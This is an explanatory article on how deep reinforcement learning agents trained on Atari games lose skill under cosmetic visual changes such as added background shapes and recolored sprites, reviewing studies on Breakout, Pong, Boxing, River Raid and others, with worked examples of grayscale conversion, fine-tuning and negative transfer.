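# Brittleness of Atari-Trained Agents to Cosmetic Visual Changes

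## What does an Atari agent see, and what counts as a cosmetic change?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, collects rewards, and adjusts its network so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more frequent. Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, are the most widely used test of the method, and the best agents now outscore people on all the standard titles. An agent's skill can depend heavily on exactly how a game looks. *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation* (Gamrian and Goldberg, 2018) describes an agent whose Breakout score fell from about 300 points to no more than 3 when a few shapes were added to the background, although the ball, paddle and bricks behaved exactly as before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human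 Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports large losses across a collection of altered games.

### The games and the learning problem

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software of the same name, which most of this research uses. It is built around an open-source emulator of the Atari console. An agent sends it joystick inputs and gets back the screen, 160 pixels wide and 210 high in a palette of 128 colors, at 60 frames per second of game time. The 18 possible inputs are nine stick positions, each with or without the button pressed. The reward at each step is usually the change in the game's score, and an episode runs from a reset until the game ends. Everything a game keeps track of while it runs has to fit in the console's 128 bytes of working memory.

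Reinforcement learning describes such a game with four ingredients. The state is the current situation. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, it comprises the positions of ball and paddle, the ball's velocity and the bricks still standing. The actions are the joystick inputs. The dynamics are the rules that produce the next state from the present state and action, written p(s′ | s, a), the probability of arriving in s′ after taking action a in state s. Rewards are the points. The agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, should make the total of future rewards as large as possible, and the usual total is a discounted one:

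r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a point that arrives a hundred steps after the next reward counts about 37% as much.

An Atari agent normally receives a picture that the game draws from its internal state, along with the rewards and a signal when the game is over. The picture is an observation of the state, which is hidden from the agent.

The original emulator is fully deterministic, so an agent can in principle earn a high score by memorizing a good sequence of button presses and ignoring the screen, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. Such an agent would pass any recoloring test. Their remedy, "sticky actions", makes the emulator sometimes repeat the previous input instead of using the new one (with probability 0.25 in the experiments of Blüml and colleagues). This disrupts the timing of a memorized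 sequence and forces the agent to use the screen.

### How the agents choose and learn

A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates how much future score each action would bring. In the design that Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the processed screen goes in, layers of small image filters and a layer of ordinary units transform it, and one number per action comes out. The agent takes the action with the highest number, except for a share of random moves that serve exploration: all of them at the start of training, one in ten after the first million frames. It stores its steps of play in a memory and learns from small batches drawn from there at random. For each stored step it computes a target,

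target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the best action a′ in the next situation s′, and then moves its old estimate Q(s, a) a little way toward that target. Suppose the step earned 1 point and the best next estimate is 10. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, and an old estimate of 8 goes up. Later versions compute the target with a second copy of the network that changes less often, which keeps training stable. During training Mnih and colleagues also cut every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1, so that the same settings would work for games with very different scores.

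A policy-gradient agent outputs a probability for each action and draws its move from those probabilities. The common actor-critic versions have a second output, V(s), which estimates the score still to come. After a few steps the agent adds up what it earned, plus its estimate for the situation it has reached, and compares this tally with V(s). The part of the training loss that does the work, as Gamrian and Goldberg write it, is

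−log π(a | s) · (tally − V(s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to the action taken. If V(s) was 5 and the tally comes to 7, the bracket is +2, and reducing the loss makes that action likelier next time. A tally of 4 gives −1 and makes it rarer. Another term keeps the probabilities from collapsing onto one action too early. Several algorithms in this family recur in the Atari experiments. A3C runs many copies of the game in parallel and A2C is its synchronized variant; PPO limits how far a single update can shift the probabilities, and IMPALA distributes the playing over many processes.

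### From the screen to the network's input

Most of these networks receive a reduced version of the raw screen, produced by a pipeline that the agent does not learn and cannot alter.

The agent chooses an input every fourth frame, about 15 times per second, and the emulator repeats that input in between. Many pipelines then merge two successive frames into one, because Atari programmers could draw an object on only every other frame. The phosphor of a 1970s television faded slowly enough to hide the gaps, but an emulator has no phosphor, so without merging the object would be missing from half of the frames.

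Preprocessing then converts the screen to grayscale and shrinks it. Mnih and colleagues scaled the screen down to 110 by 84 pixels and cropped it to an 84 by 84 square around the playing area. Blüml and colleagues resized it directly to 84 by 84 for the PPO agents they trained themselves. The difference can matter for tests of appearance, because a change near the edge of the screen may fall outside the crop but survive direct resizing. Each pixel covers roughly two by two original pixels in the cropped picture, and about two across by two and a half down in the directly resized one. A ball only a few pixels across becomes a handful of gray values, possibly blended with whatever is behind it.

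Finally, the pipeline stacks the four most recent processed pictures. A single picture shows where the ball is but not where it is heading. Four in a row show both, which is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes stacking as a short-term memory. The complete input is a block of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers that covers about a quarter of a second of play. The last dimension holds four moments in time, not color channels, as *A quantum-classical reinforcement learning model to play Atari games* (2024) explains.

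The grayscale step deserves some arithmetic, because every recoloring experiment passes through it. The usual formula, as the documentation page OpenCV's *Color conversions* gives it for a widely used image-processing library, is

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue on a scale from 0 to 255 and Y is the resulting brightness. The weights follow the human eye, which is most sensitive to green. Pure red (255, 0, 0) becomes 0.299 × 255 ≈ 76. Pure green becomes 150 and pure blue 29.

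Most agents therefore receive a recoloring only as a change in brightness. Turning a red car pure green roughly doubles its gray value, from 76 to 150, which changes the input considerably. Turning it a darker green (0, 130, 0) leaves the gray value at 76, because 0.587 × 130 also comes to 76. The agent will play exactly as before, and an experimenter who looks only at the colored screen might take this as evidence of robustness, even though the agent's input did not change. Recoloring can also hide objects from the agent. A person with normal color vision can easily see a red ball on that darker green background, but the ball and background have the same gray value, so the ball is invisible in the grayscale picture. A fair test of a recolored game should check the gray values as well as the colors.

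### A definition of cosmetic change

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a base game M = (S, A, r, T), made up of states, actions, rewards and dynamics, and add an observation function φ that turns each state into what the agent receives. In these terms, a cosmetic change replaces φ, the function that draws the screen, but leaves the hidden state, dynamics and rewards the same.

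Song and colleagues then split the picture into two parts. One part shows the things that matter, such as the avatar, monsters and items, and stays constant across versions. The other shows things that carry no lasting information, such as background textures, and only this part varies. This scheme fits an altered background well but doesn't cover a recolored ball or paddle, because recoloring changes how something important is drawn. Recoloring is still a cosmetic change, since the underlying game stays the same.

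An experimenter can check whether a change fits this definition by recording the joystick inputs from a stretch of play and replaying them in the altered game. If the base game is the same and any randomness is fixed, positions and scores must match in both versions on every frame. The recorded play has to involve the altered object, or a match is little evidence that the base game is the same.

For a test to be fair, the new picture must also let the player tell apart situations that call for different actions, as the example of the red ball on the green background shows. Painting the ball the same color as its background doesn't change the states, dynamics or rewards, but it makes the game nearly unplayable. Milder cases occur in real experiments. The green lines that Gamrian and Goldberg drew across Breakout cover parts of the ball in some frames.

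Many altered Atari games don't meet the definition of a cosmetic change. A new maze in Ms. Pac-Man changes the layout. In one altered Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which changes the game's dynamics. Adding gravity that drags the player's character downward changes the physics. An agent may do badly on any of these for reasons unrelated to how the screen looks. Even a change that is hard to notice may not be cosmetic. Blüml and colleagues moved the protective shields in Space Invaders by one to three pixels, which people often overlook, but the shields now stop missiles in slightly different places.

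The games' source code is not public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) alters the games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colors of the cars, and setting them all to zero paints every car black. Cells 33 to 43 govern the cars' movement, and giving them one common value makes the cars drive in columns. Both changes overwrite memory, but only the first is cosmetic, because "hidden state" means the variables on which the rules of the game depend, and the cars' colors are not among them. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) separates the underlying state from a "context", a setting that stays fixed throughout an episode and may affect the drawing function, the dynamics, the rewards or the starting position. A color scheme is a context that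 affects only the drawing. The survey classes the alternative game modes that came with the original Atari cartridges as variations in starting state, dynamics and picture together, which makes them a poor way to test the effect of appearance alone.

Some borderline changes need to be checked case by case. Replacing a sprite, the small picture that represents a character or object, is cosmetic only if the game's rules treat the new sprite as occupying the same space. If the game registers a hit whenever two drawn shapes overlap, a wider sprite is also a bigger target. Removing something that looks like scenery can also change the game. The shields in Space Invaders, for example, block missiles from both sides. Even a purely decorative object can carry information if it moves or changes along with something the player needs to know.

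### Three tests and one measure

Researchers can run three easily confused experiments on an altered game. In a zero-shot test, the trained network plays the altered game with no further training. In fine-tuning, training continues on the altered game from the trained network's existing weights, sometimes with certain layers frozen or reset to random values. In training from scratch, a new network learns only from the altered game.

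A low zero-shot score means that the policy did not transfer, but the altered picture may also have been unplayable. Training from scratch on the altered picture is the natural control. If a fresh agent reaches the usual score, the picture contains what an agent needs. That score is no evidence of robustness, though, because the agent was trained on the altered picture. Fine-tuning also needs the comparison with training from scratch. Almost any network will improve given enough frames, so the earlier training has helped only if the fine-tuned agent reaches a given score sooner than the fresh one. Gamrian and Goldberg ran all three experiments on Breakout, with 60 million frames for each training run. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) evaluates zero-shot play and fine-tuning separately on Atari's game modes. This is the right approach because a network can fail immediately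 in a new version and still have features that speed up relearning.

Gamrian and Goldberg use "zero-shot" more loosely, for a method that keeps the policy frozen and trains a second network to translate the altered images back into the original style. The second network trains on images from the altered game, so the system as a whole has seen the new look before its test.

To compare losses across games with very different scores, Blüml and colleagues use a relative measure, the performance change. Write M for the agent's average score and R for the average score of random play:

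performance change = [(M_altered − R_altered) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

If random play earns 2 points in both versions of a game, and an agent scores 302 on the original and 5 on the altered version, the agent's margin over random play falls from 300 points to 3. The performance change is (3 − 300) / 300 = −0.99, or −99%. A value of 0 means no change, +100% means that the margin has doubled, and −100% means that the agent does no better than random play on the altered version.

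The formula uses a separate random baseline for each version because some alterations make a game easier or harder for every player. If random play earned 5 points on the altered game in the example, the agent's 5 points would be no better than random and the result would be −100%. For a strictly cosmetic change, the two baselines should match apart from sampling noise, because random play doesn't depend on what is on the screen. A clear gap between them is a sign that something besides the picture has changed.

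The measure compares an agent with its own earlier score, so it does not rank agents against one another. An agent that falls from 302 to 152 has a performance change of −50%, while one that scores 52 in both versions has a change of 0, even though it plays the altered game worse. The measure is also erratic for agents that barely beat random play in the original game, because the denominator is close to zero and a few lucky points can look like an enormous gain.

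## What happens when irrelevant shapes are added to Breakout?

In Breakout, only the ball crosses the dark area between the bricks and the paddle, so an experimenter can draw there without changing anything the rules depend on. Gamrian and Goldberg made four such versions for a paper first circulated in 2018 and published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2019. One version has a brick-sized rectangle at a fixed place in the middle of the screen. In another, a square moves to another of three fixed places every 1,000 steps. A third has green lines of different sizes in the background, and the last has diagonal lines on the left side.

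Gamrian and Goldberg used an A3C agent whose network receives a single 80 by 80 image at each step instead of the usual stack of four. It has to get the ball's direction from an LSTM, a layer that carries memory from one step to the next. This setup can pass 400 points on the ordinary game. For the transfer test, they stopped training once the agent reached 300 points, which took 43 million frames, and then had it play each altered version with no further training.

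The trained agent scored 302 points on the original game, 3 with the rectangle, 2 with the green lines, and 0 with either the moving square or the diagonals. Mnih and colleagues report that random play in Breakout scores about 1 point per game, so on the altered versions the agent did barely better than random play, or no better. Every brick is worth at least 1 point, so the agent broke no bricks in the two versions where it scored 0.

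When a second network redrew each altered frame in the original style, the same frozen policy scored at least 300 on all four versions. The redrawn frames were made only from the altered ones, so the altered frames must have contained the information the agent needed to play.

### Retraining from the old weights

The failed network might still have useful parts, such as filters that pick out a small moving ball. Gamrian and Goldberg tested this by comparing a fresh network with four ways of reusing the old one. For each setting, they averaged three runs of 60 million frames, each with a different random seed.

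| Setting | First three convolutional layers | Remaining layers, including the LSTM | Output layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | random start, trained | random start, trained | random start, trained |
| Full fine-tuning | copied, trained | copied, trained | copied, trained |
| Random output | copied, trained | copied, trained | random start, trained |
| Partial fine-tuning | copied, frozen | copied, trained | copied, trained |
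| Partial, random rest | copied, frozen | random start, trained | random start, trained |

The convolutional layers are banks of small image filters at the front of the network. Freezing them preserves how the agent already processes images and lets only the later layers adapt. Resetting the output layers discards what the agent learned about choosing actions, while the rest of the network continues training from its existing weights.

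None of the four fine-tuning methods beat training from scratch. At best, an agent that started from trained weights needed as many frames as one that started from nothing, so the 43 million frames of earlier training gave it no head start. The rectangle produced the clearest losses, even though it changes only a small number of pixels. On that version, agents trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while agents with copied weights struggled to pass 200 in the same number of frames, and their results varied widely between runs.

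### Negative transfer

Researchers call this outcome negative transfer. *Reset & Distill* (2024) gives the usual definition, in which a model that carries over earlier learning does worse on a new task than a model that learns the task from scratch. Here, the earlier training did harm because the agents that had it stayed near 200 points, while those trained from scratch scored above 300. If both types had reached 300 points at the same time, the transfer would have been zero.

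Knowing how to play Breakout could make the altered game harder to learn, possibly because of the policy-gradient loss. Suppose the altered picture leads the trained network to give a bad action a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's raw score for that action is proportional to 1 − π(a | s), which is 0.01. For a fresh network that divides its probability evenly among Breakout's four actions, this factor is 0.75, so the same bad result produces a gradient 75 times as large. The trained network also tries the other three actions only once in a hundred steps, so it gets little evidence that they are better. The entropy term in the loss counteracts this, and it is a guess that this happened in the Breakout runs, but it would fit with Gamrian and Goldberg's remark that their agent learns to score with as few actions as possible.

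Frozen layers can cause a different problem. In *Component Transfer Learning for Deep RL Based on Abstract Representations*, van Driessel and Francois-Lavet (2021) trained agents on small mazes and then inverted the colors. They froze everything except the encoder, which turns the picture into a short description, so it had to learn to produce the old descriptions from the new pictures. This failed in 19 of 22 attempts starting from one trained network, but in only 1 of 22 starting from another. In most of the failures, the encoder had learned a flipped version of the old description, with the left and right sides of the maze swapped. That solution already had a small training error, and the frozen parts made it hard for the encoder to move away from it.

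Neither account is complete. Another possible explanation is loss of plasticity, the tendency of a network to learn less easily after long training. *Reset & Distill* reports severe negative transfer in simulated robot-arm tasks, with PPO and one other algorithm, and finds that existing work on plasticity does not explain it well.

### How much weight the Breakout results can bear

The zero-shot scores come from one test game per version. One game is too few to rank a score of 3 above a score of 0, but bad luck is very unlikely to explain why an agent that normally scores about 300 points scored close to zero in all four versions.

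The fine-tuning results are less certain because they rest on three runs per setting, and results varied widely among the agents with copied weights. If success depends as heavily on the particular trained network as it did in the maze experiments, three runs could easily give a misleading average. Gamrian and Goldberg also list a single learning rate for A3C, 0.0001, and a rate that suits a network trained from scratch may not suit one that has to unlearn something.

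The green lines sometimes cover part of the ball, which might slow down retraining. This can't explain a score of 2, because the frozen policy reached 300 on the same version with redrawn frames. The rectangle is the size of a brick, so a network that has learned to respond to bricks might respond to it too. A shape unlike anything in the game would have been a better test of how irrelevant shapes affect the agent.

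The main limitation of this evidence is that it comes from one game and one algorithm. Gamrian and Goldberg report a similar zero-shot failure for an A2C agent in Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game, but its levels differ in road width as well as scenery. Within Breakout, the result can depend on the algorithm. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, all on the same network design, and then changed the color of the bricks. The DQN agents, and those of a DQN variant called QR-DQN, lost nearly their whole score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. A2C is closely related to the algorithm that failed when Gamrian and Goldberg added a rectangle. A policy-gradient agent can evidently tolerate one cosmetic change to Breakout and fail on another,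 so the four zero and near-zero scores don't measure how fragile such agents are in general.

### An earlier experiment on Pong

Gamrian and Goldberg describe their fine-tuning results as consistent with *Progressive Neural Networks* (Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2016), an earlier study of altered Pong games. The figures only partly support this.

The Pong study also used A3C. Its versions of the game include noisy, recolored, zoomed and flipped images. Flipping the image doesn't change the underlying game, but it is a harsh change because the same joystick input now moves the paddle down the screen instead of up. The measure of success was the area under the learning curve, which adds up an agent's score over all of training and so rewards a quick start as well as a high final score. A network trained from scratch on the altered game counts as 100%.

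When Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues copied a trained network and retrained only its output layer, the result was 35% on average, with a median of 7%. This strong negative transfer agrees with Gamrian and Goldberg's general message. Retraining the whole copied network raised the average to 181% and the median to 160%. This full fine-tuning clearly succeeded in Pong but never beat training from scratch in Breakout. It is the only method of reuse the two studies share, because Gamrian and Goldberg never retrained the output layer alone.

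The results may differ partly because the Pong study kept only the best 3 of 25 runs, which hides unlucky starts, whereas Gamrian and Goldberg averaged three unselected runs. But keeping the best runs should also improve the results of networks trained from scratch. The failure of output-only retraining is easier to accept because it fits other evidence that freezing layers hurts performance. *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?* reports that fine-tuning the copied layers generally works better than freezing them, and that the benefit of transfer varies greatly between pairs of tasks.

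### Later attempts at fine-tuning

In *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018) trained a DQN agent on Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, then altered the picture with random noise, grid lines, inverted colors or a reduction in size. Without retraining, the agent averaged −15.9 under mild noise and −20.9 with inverted colors, where it lost almost every point. Ordinary fine-tuning worked very well for noise, reaching twice the performance of a fresh network, the top of their scale. It failed for inverted colors, where a fresh network did better. These are averages of three runs.

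Inverting the image turns a bright ball on a dark background into a dark ball on a bright one, so a filter that used to respond to the ball may now respond in the opposite direction. That would explain why the old weights interfered with fine-tuning. It does not explain the Breakout result, because the ball and paddle looked the same as before and the only change was an added rectangle. By that reasoning, fine-tuning should have been easy.

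The Atari cartridges' built-in game modes offer a partial check, although few of them change only the picture. One mode of Breakout hides the bricks except for a brief flash when the ball hits one. The rules stay the same, but the player loses useful information, so the change is more than cosmetic. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, which averaged five runs, a DQN agent trained on the ordinary game scored 43.4 in this mode with no retraining. Its score fell to 11.5 after 10 million frames of fine-tuning, then rose to 69.1 after 50 million. Agents trained from scratch reached 67.6 in 50 million frames, with a standard deviation of 32.4 between runs, so starting from the old weights made no detectable difference by then. Fine-tuned agents did better, at 96.1, if their original training had included two standard precautions against overfitting: randomly switching off units and penalizing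 large weights. In a similar Space Invaders mode, with invisible aliens, fine-tuning without these precautions scored modestly higher than training from scratch, 574.1 against 518.0.

The broadest comparison is more favorable to fine-tuning. In *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering*, Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues (2022) tested Rainbow-IQN, a much-improved descendant of DQN, on all 72 built-in versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They trained fine-tuned and fresh agents for 10 million steps in each new version, choosing the learning settings for fine-tuning separately. The fine-tuned agent did better in most cases. Most of these versions change the rules or how objects move, which should make transfer harder than a cosmetic change would, so the Breakout result looks more like a special case than a general rule. However, agents that lead at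 10 million steps could still score lower at 60 million, where Gamrian and Goldberg saw the gap.

More recent studies of altered Atari games have mostly not tested retraining. Blüml and colleagues and Beylier and colleagues both evaluated their agents without any fine-tuning, so nobody seems to have directly repeated the Breakout retraining experiment with newer agents.

The 72 versions include one near-cosmetic change to Breakout that an agent could handle. The timed versions show the seconds elapsed where the score used to be, and the player has only one wall to clear instead of two, but the ball, paddle and bricks move exactly as in the ordinary game. Agents trained on the ordinary game, with no retraining, sometimes outscored agents that Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues had trained on the timed versions for 200 million steps. The digits at the top of the screen change throughout ordinary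 training, so an agent can learn to ignore them, but it has no such chance with the rectangle that Gamrian and Goldberg added, because that space was always empty during training.

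## Which changes of color and appearance ruin an agent, and which do not?

In Breakout, adding a rectangle to an empty part of the screen ruined one agent's play, while replacing the score with a clock hardly affected another's. Finding out why requires testing the same agents on many such changes in several games. Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of these versions change the gameplay, for instance by stopping the cars in Freeway or removing the enemies from Seaquest, a submarine game. Nine change little or nothing except the picture.

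### How overwriting memory changes a color

The Atari 2600 has no picture memory. According to *Atari 2600 Specifications*, a program controls the picture only by writing values to the video chip, line by line as the television draws, and each object has a single color. A game that keeps an object's color in working memory therefore reads that value each time it draws the object. If HackAtari changes the value, the game's own drawing routine draws the whole object in the new color.

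Someone first has to find the right RAM cell. OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* describes a script for doing this. The user pauses the game, enters a cell number and a new value, and checks whether an object's color or position has changed. Some games keep two copies of a value but use only one. In Pong, Delfosse and colleagues found the position of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game overwrites any new value in cell 50 at the next step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle.

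HackAtari can also recolor a game without touching its memory, by swapping pixel values in the finished picture. This works for any Atari game and can't affect the rules, because the game never receives the edited picture. But it is slow, and Delfosse and colleagues recommend it only for testing agents or building stored datasets. Blüml and colleagues altered memory instead, which is fast but could change more than the picture, so each of their cosmetic changes needs checking.

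### The test and the scores

The test uses agents trained with six algorithms: DQN, PPO, IMPALA and three variants of DQN. Among the variants, C51 predicts a distribution of future scores for each action instead of a single number, M-DQN adds an entropy term to the reward to stabilize training, and i-DQN learns a chain of value estimates so that it can make several of DQN's updates at once. All the agents use the same convolutional network except IMPALA, which uses a more complex one.

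Every agent was trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at the console's normal speed. Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and took the other pixel-based agents from published collections. Each agent then played 30 episodes of each version without further training, ten for each of three random seeds. Sticky actions and a random number of idle steps (up to 30) at the start kept the episodes from being identical.

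The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the sorted results so that one freak game has no effect. The paper describes its three seeds as separately trained agents in one place and as evaluation seeds in another. If they are only evaluation seeds, the published confidence intervals reflect random variation during play but not differences between trained networks.

The table gives the score on the original game, then on the altered one. The percentage is the change in performance, calculated using the random-play scores that Blüml and colleagues report for each version.

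| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid, new color set | 14,030 → 439 (−108%) | 16,186 → 368 (−108%) | 17,421 → 721 (−105%) |
| Boxing, player red | 92 → −2 (−103%) | 99 → −1 (−102%) | 94 → −3 (−104%) |
| Breakout, ball and paddle red | 123 → 4 (−98%) | 391 → 4 (−99%) | 303 → 76 (−75%) |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 867 → 71 (−92%) | 1,052 → 271 (−74%) | 1,215 → 205 (−83%) |
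| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 (−63%) | 31 → 25 (−19%) | 33 → 28 (−15%) |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 867 → 480 (−45%) | 1,052 → 1,313 (+25%) | 1,215 → 1,122 (−8%) |
| StarGunner, mountains stand still | 59,269 → 46,950 (−21%) | 29,288 → 19,562 (−34%) | 166,881 → 159,169 (−5%) |
| StarGunner, mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 (−14%) | 29,288 → 15,781 (−47%) | 166,881 → 171,169 (+3%) |
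| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 (+18%) | 391 → 413 (+6%) | 303 → 247 (−18%) |

All three agents lose most of their skill under the first four changes. In Boxing, a player earns points by hitting the opponent, and an agent that used to win by more than 90 points now roughly ties, as random play does. All six algorithms score between −7 and −1. In Breakout with a red ball and paddle, C51 scores 2 points, i-DQN 8 and M-DQN 15. Only IMPALA keeps a substantial part of its score.

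The strangest result is in River Raid, in which the player flies a jet along a river and shoots at targets. With the new colors, the agents do worse than random play, which earns 1,476 points. The five algorithms tested on this game score between 234 and 721. The agents are evidently still responding to the screen, because an agent that ignored it should do about as well as random play. They may be steering into the banks or holding their fire, but the scores alone don't show which.

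The changes lower down the table do much less damage, and some have no detectable effect. With red bricks, the confidence intervals for the original and altered games overlap for all three agents, so DQN's apparent gain of 18% is probably noise. PPO's loss of nearly half its score when the mountains are removed from StarGunner is also uncertain, because its interval on the original game runs from 15,737 to 42,162. DQN's drop in Amidar when pigs replace the usual enemies is more certain, because its interval is 771 to 956 with the usual enemies and 316 to 664 with pigs. That drop is substantial, though smaller than the one caused by the paint roller.

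### Did anything besides the picture change?

As a first check, random play scores about the same on the original and altered games in all nine cases. In River Raid, for example, the scores are 1,534 and 1,476. But random play makes no progress in some games. In Freeway, it never gets a chicken across the road, so its scores would not reveal a change in how the cars behave.

Blüml and colleagues also tested agents that are a better control because they receive a binary mask, which shows every object as a plain block on an empty background, without its color or drawn shape. A cosmetic change barely alters this input, so a large drop in score would suggest that the game's rules had also changed.

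| Game and change | Binary-mask agent, original | Binary-mask agent, altered |
|---|---|---|
| River Raid, new color set | 7,958 | 7,850 |
| Boxing, player red | 96 | 96 |
| Breakout, ball and paddle red | 259 | 256 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 259 | 278 |
| Amidar, player drawn as a paint roller | 525 | 535 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 525 | 513 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 33 | 33 |

These scores barely change, which is good evidence that the seven versions play like the originals. In StarGunner, where the player shoots down invading ships, the binary-mask agent never learned to play properly, scoring 962 points against 675 for random play. An agent whose input has a separate layer for each kind of object does well, and its score of 88,787 hardly changes when the mountains disappear (87,287) or stand still (84,487).

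However, the layered agent's score falls from 527 to 108 with Amidar's pigs. The pigs can't be much harder to avoid, since the binary-mask agent copes with them. The layered agent probably does worse because pigs count as a new kind of object and appear in a layer that was always empty during training.

In Asterix, a HackAtari switch that replaces the hero with his friend Obelix changes more than the character's appearance. Random play's score rises from 219 to 2,063 points, and IMPALA's rises from 3,543 to 240,218. HackAtari's *Modifications* page describes Obelix as a different play mode, so IMPALA's higher score doesn't show whether it is robust to a new sprite.

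### Could the agents still see the objects?

A visual change that leaves the rules alone can still make a test unfair, because an object may become invisible in grayscale. Binary-mask agents' scores don't show whether this has happened, since these agents receive a block for each object whatever its contrast. The human players tested by Blüml and colleagues kept up their scores in recolored Boxing and Breakout, but they saw the games in color, so their scores don't show it either.

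The new colors' gray values would be enough to answer the question, but Blüml and colleagues give only the colors' names. Black is the only one whose name is enough, because every shade called black has a gray value at or near 0. Freeway's road is a medium gray, so the black cars should be easy to see.

For Freeway, unlike the other eight versions, there is also a control: Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents from scratch on black cars. These agents scored 32.7, slightly above the 31.4 of agents trained and tested on the normal colors, so the black cars clearly leave enough information in the picture. Agents trained on the normal colors scored only 24.6 with black cars, almost exactly what Blüml and colleagues found later. Delfosse's agents had trained for 10 million frames and Blüml's for 200 million, so twenty times as much training on the original game did little to protect PPO from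 this change.

The recolored ball in Breakout should also be visible. It spends most of its flight against a black background, which has a gray value of 0. Pure red has a gray value of 76, and even a dark red of (130, 0, 0) has a gray value of 39. IMPALA's score of 76 points is further evidence, because an agent can't return the ball often enough to earn that many points without some idea of where it is.

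The size of the change is easy to overestimate in this case. Breakout's ball and paddle are already a muted red in the emulator's usual palette, about (200, 72, 72), which gives

Y = 0.299 × 200 + 0.587 × 72 + 0.114 × 72 ≈ 110.

Switching to pure red would lower the gray value from 110 to 76. HackAtari may use a different shade, but the agents seem to have lost nearly all their skill because one red replaced another.

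The effect of recoloring is harder to predict in Boxing. The player normally controls a white boxer against a black one, and Atari Archive's *Boxing* remarks that the two are easy to tell apart even on a black-and-white television. If we assume pure colors for simplicity, white has a grayscale brightness of 255, red 76 and black 0. A red boxer is therefore much closer in brightness to the opponent than to the white boxer the agent trained with. A network that identifies its own boxer as the bright one could mistake the red boxer for the opponent or fail to find it.

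The green ring may add to the problem. Some greens have the same gray value as red, so the boxer could have lost contrast with the floor as well. Agents that receive the objects in their new shades but without the background still score 80 in recolored Boxing, down from 94. This shows that the boxers remain distinguishable from each other, but it can't rule out poor contrast with the ring, because the mask removes the ring. Training an agent from scratch with a red boxer would settle the question, but Blüml and colleagues trained their agents only on the original games.

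This doubt is serious in River Raid. The paper's appendix describes the switch as changing the player's color, but according to HackAtari's documentation, it gives every element of the game a new color set, and a separate switch recolors only the objects. The documentation is probably right, since the switch is named "game_color_change". If the new colors of the river and its banks have similar gray values, the agent can't see where it will crash, although a person easily could.

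In River Raid, the agents that see objects without a background score almost as well with the new colors, falling only from 7,948 to 7,638, so the new shades of the jet and its targets do them little harm. The pixel-based agents probably fail because of the river and banks, or because the objects no longer stand out against them. This makes River Raid a poor leading example of brittleness, even though its losses are the largest in the table. Breakout's red ball and paddle are a better example, since there is good reason to think the agent's picture still contained what it needed.

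### What the damaging changes have in common

The number of altered pixels poorly predicts how much an agent's score will drop. Turning all 108 bricks of Breakout's wall red alters thousands of pixels, yet DQN and PPO play as well as before. They lose almost all of their score when the ball and paddle change appearance, even though the two together cover fewer than a hundred pixels.

A large shift in gray value isn't enough to ruin an agent either. Painting a bright car black changes its brightness about as much as possible, yet PPO and IMPALA lose less than a fifth of their score in Freeway. Part of this resilience may come from the game's rules, though. A car that hits the chicken only knocks it back and stuns it for a few seconds, so a player who just holds the stick forward should still get a good number of chickens across. Random play gets none across, so the performance change credits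 PPO with points that require little attention to the cars. DQN's fall from 27 to 10 is harder to dismiss, and C51 also drops, from 32 to 18.

The object's role in the game fits the results better. The four most damaging changes all alter the figure the agent controls: its boxer, its paddle, its character in Amidar, or, in River Raid, its jet along with everything else. The milder changes leave that figure alone. This makes sense because nearly every decision in these games depends on where the player's figure is relative to something else. In Breakout, an agent that can't locate its paddle can't determine which way to move, however well it tracks the ball.

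The bricks matter much less from moment to moment. The reward for a brick depends on its color, according to the Farama Foundation, which maintains the current version of the emulator. But the rows stay in the same places when they all turn red, so a player can still tell the valuable bricks by their height. And if training reduces every positive reward to 1, as Mnih and colleagues did, the agent never learns that some bricks are worth more than others.

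Amidar allows the cleanest comparison, because both of its changes replace one drawn character with another in the same game. The player must cover every path of a grid while avoiding enemies. DQN's score falls from 867 to 71 when the player becomes a paint roller, and to 480 when the enemies become pigs. PPO does better against pigs than against the usual enemies. Familiarity is unlikely to explain the difference between the two changes. A change to working memory can only select pictures that the cartridge already stores, and in the arcade original the paint roller and the pigs appear together on alternate levels. If the Atari version follows that pattern, an agent good enough to reach the second level has encountered both in training.

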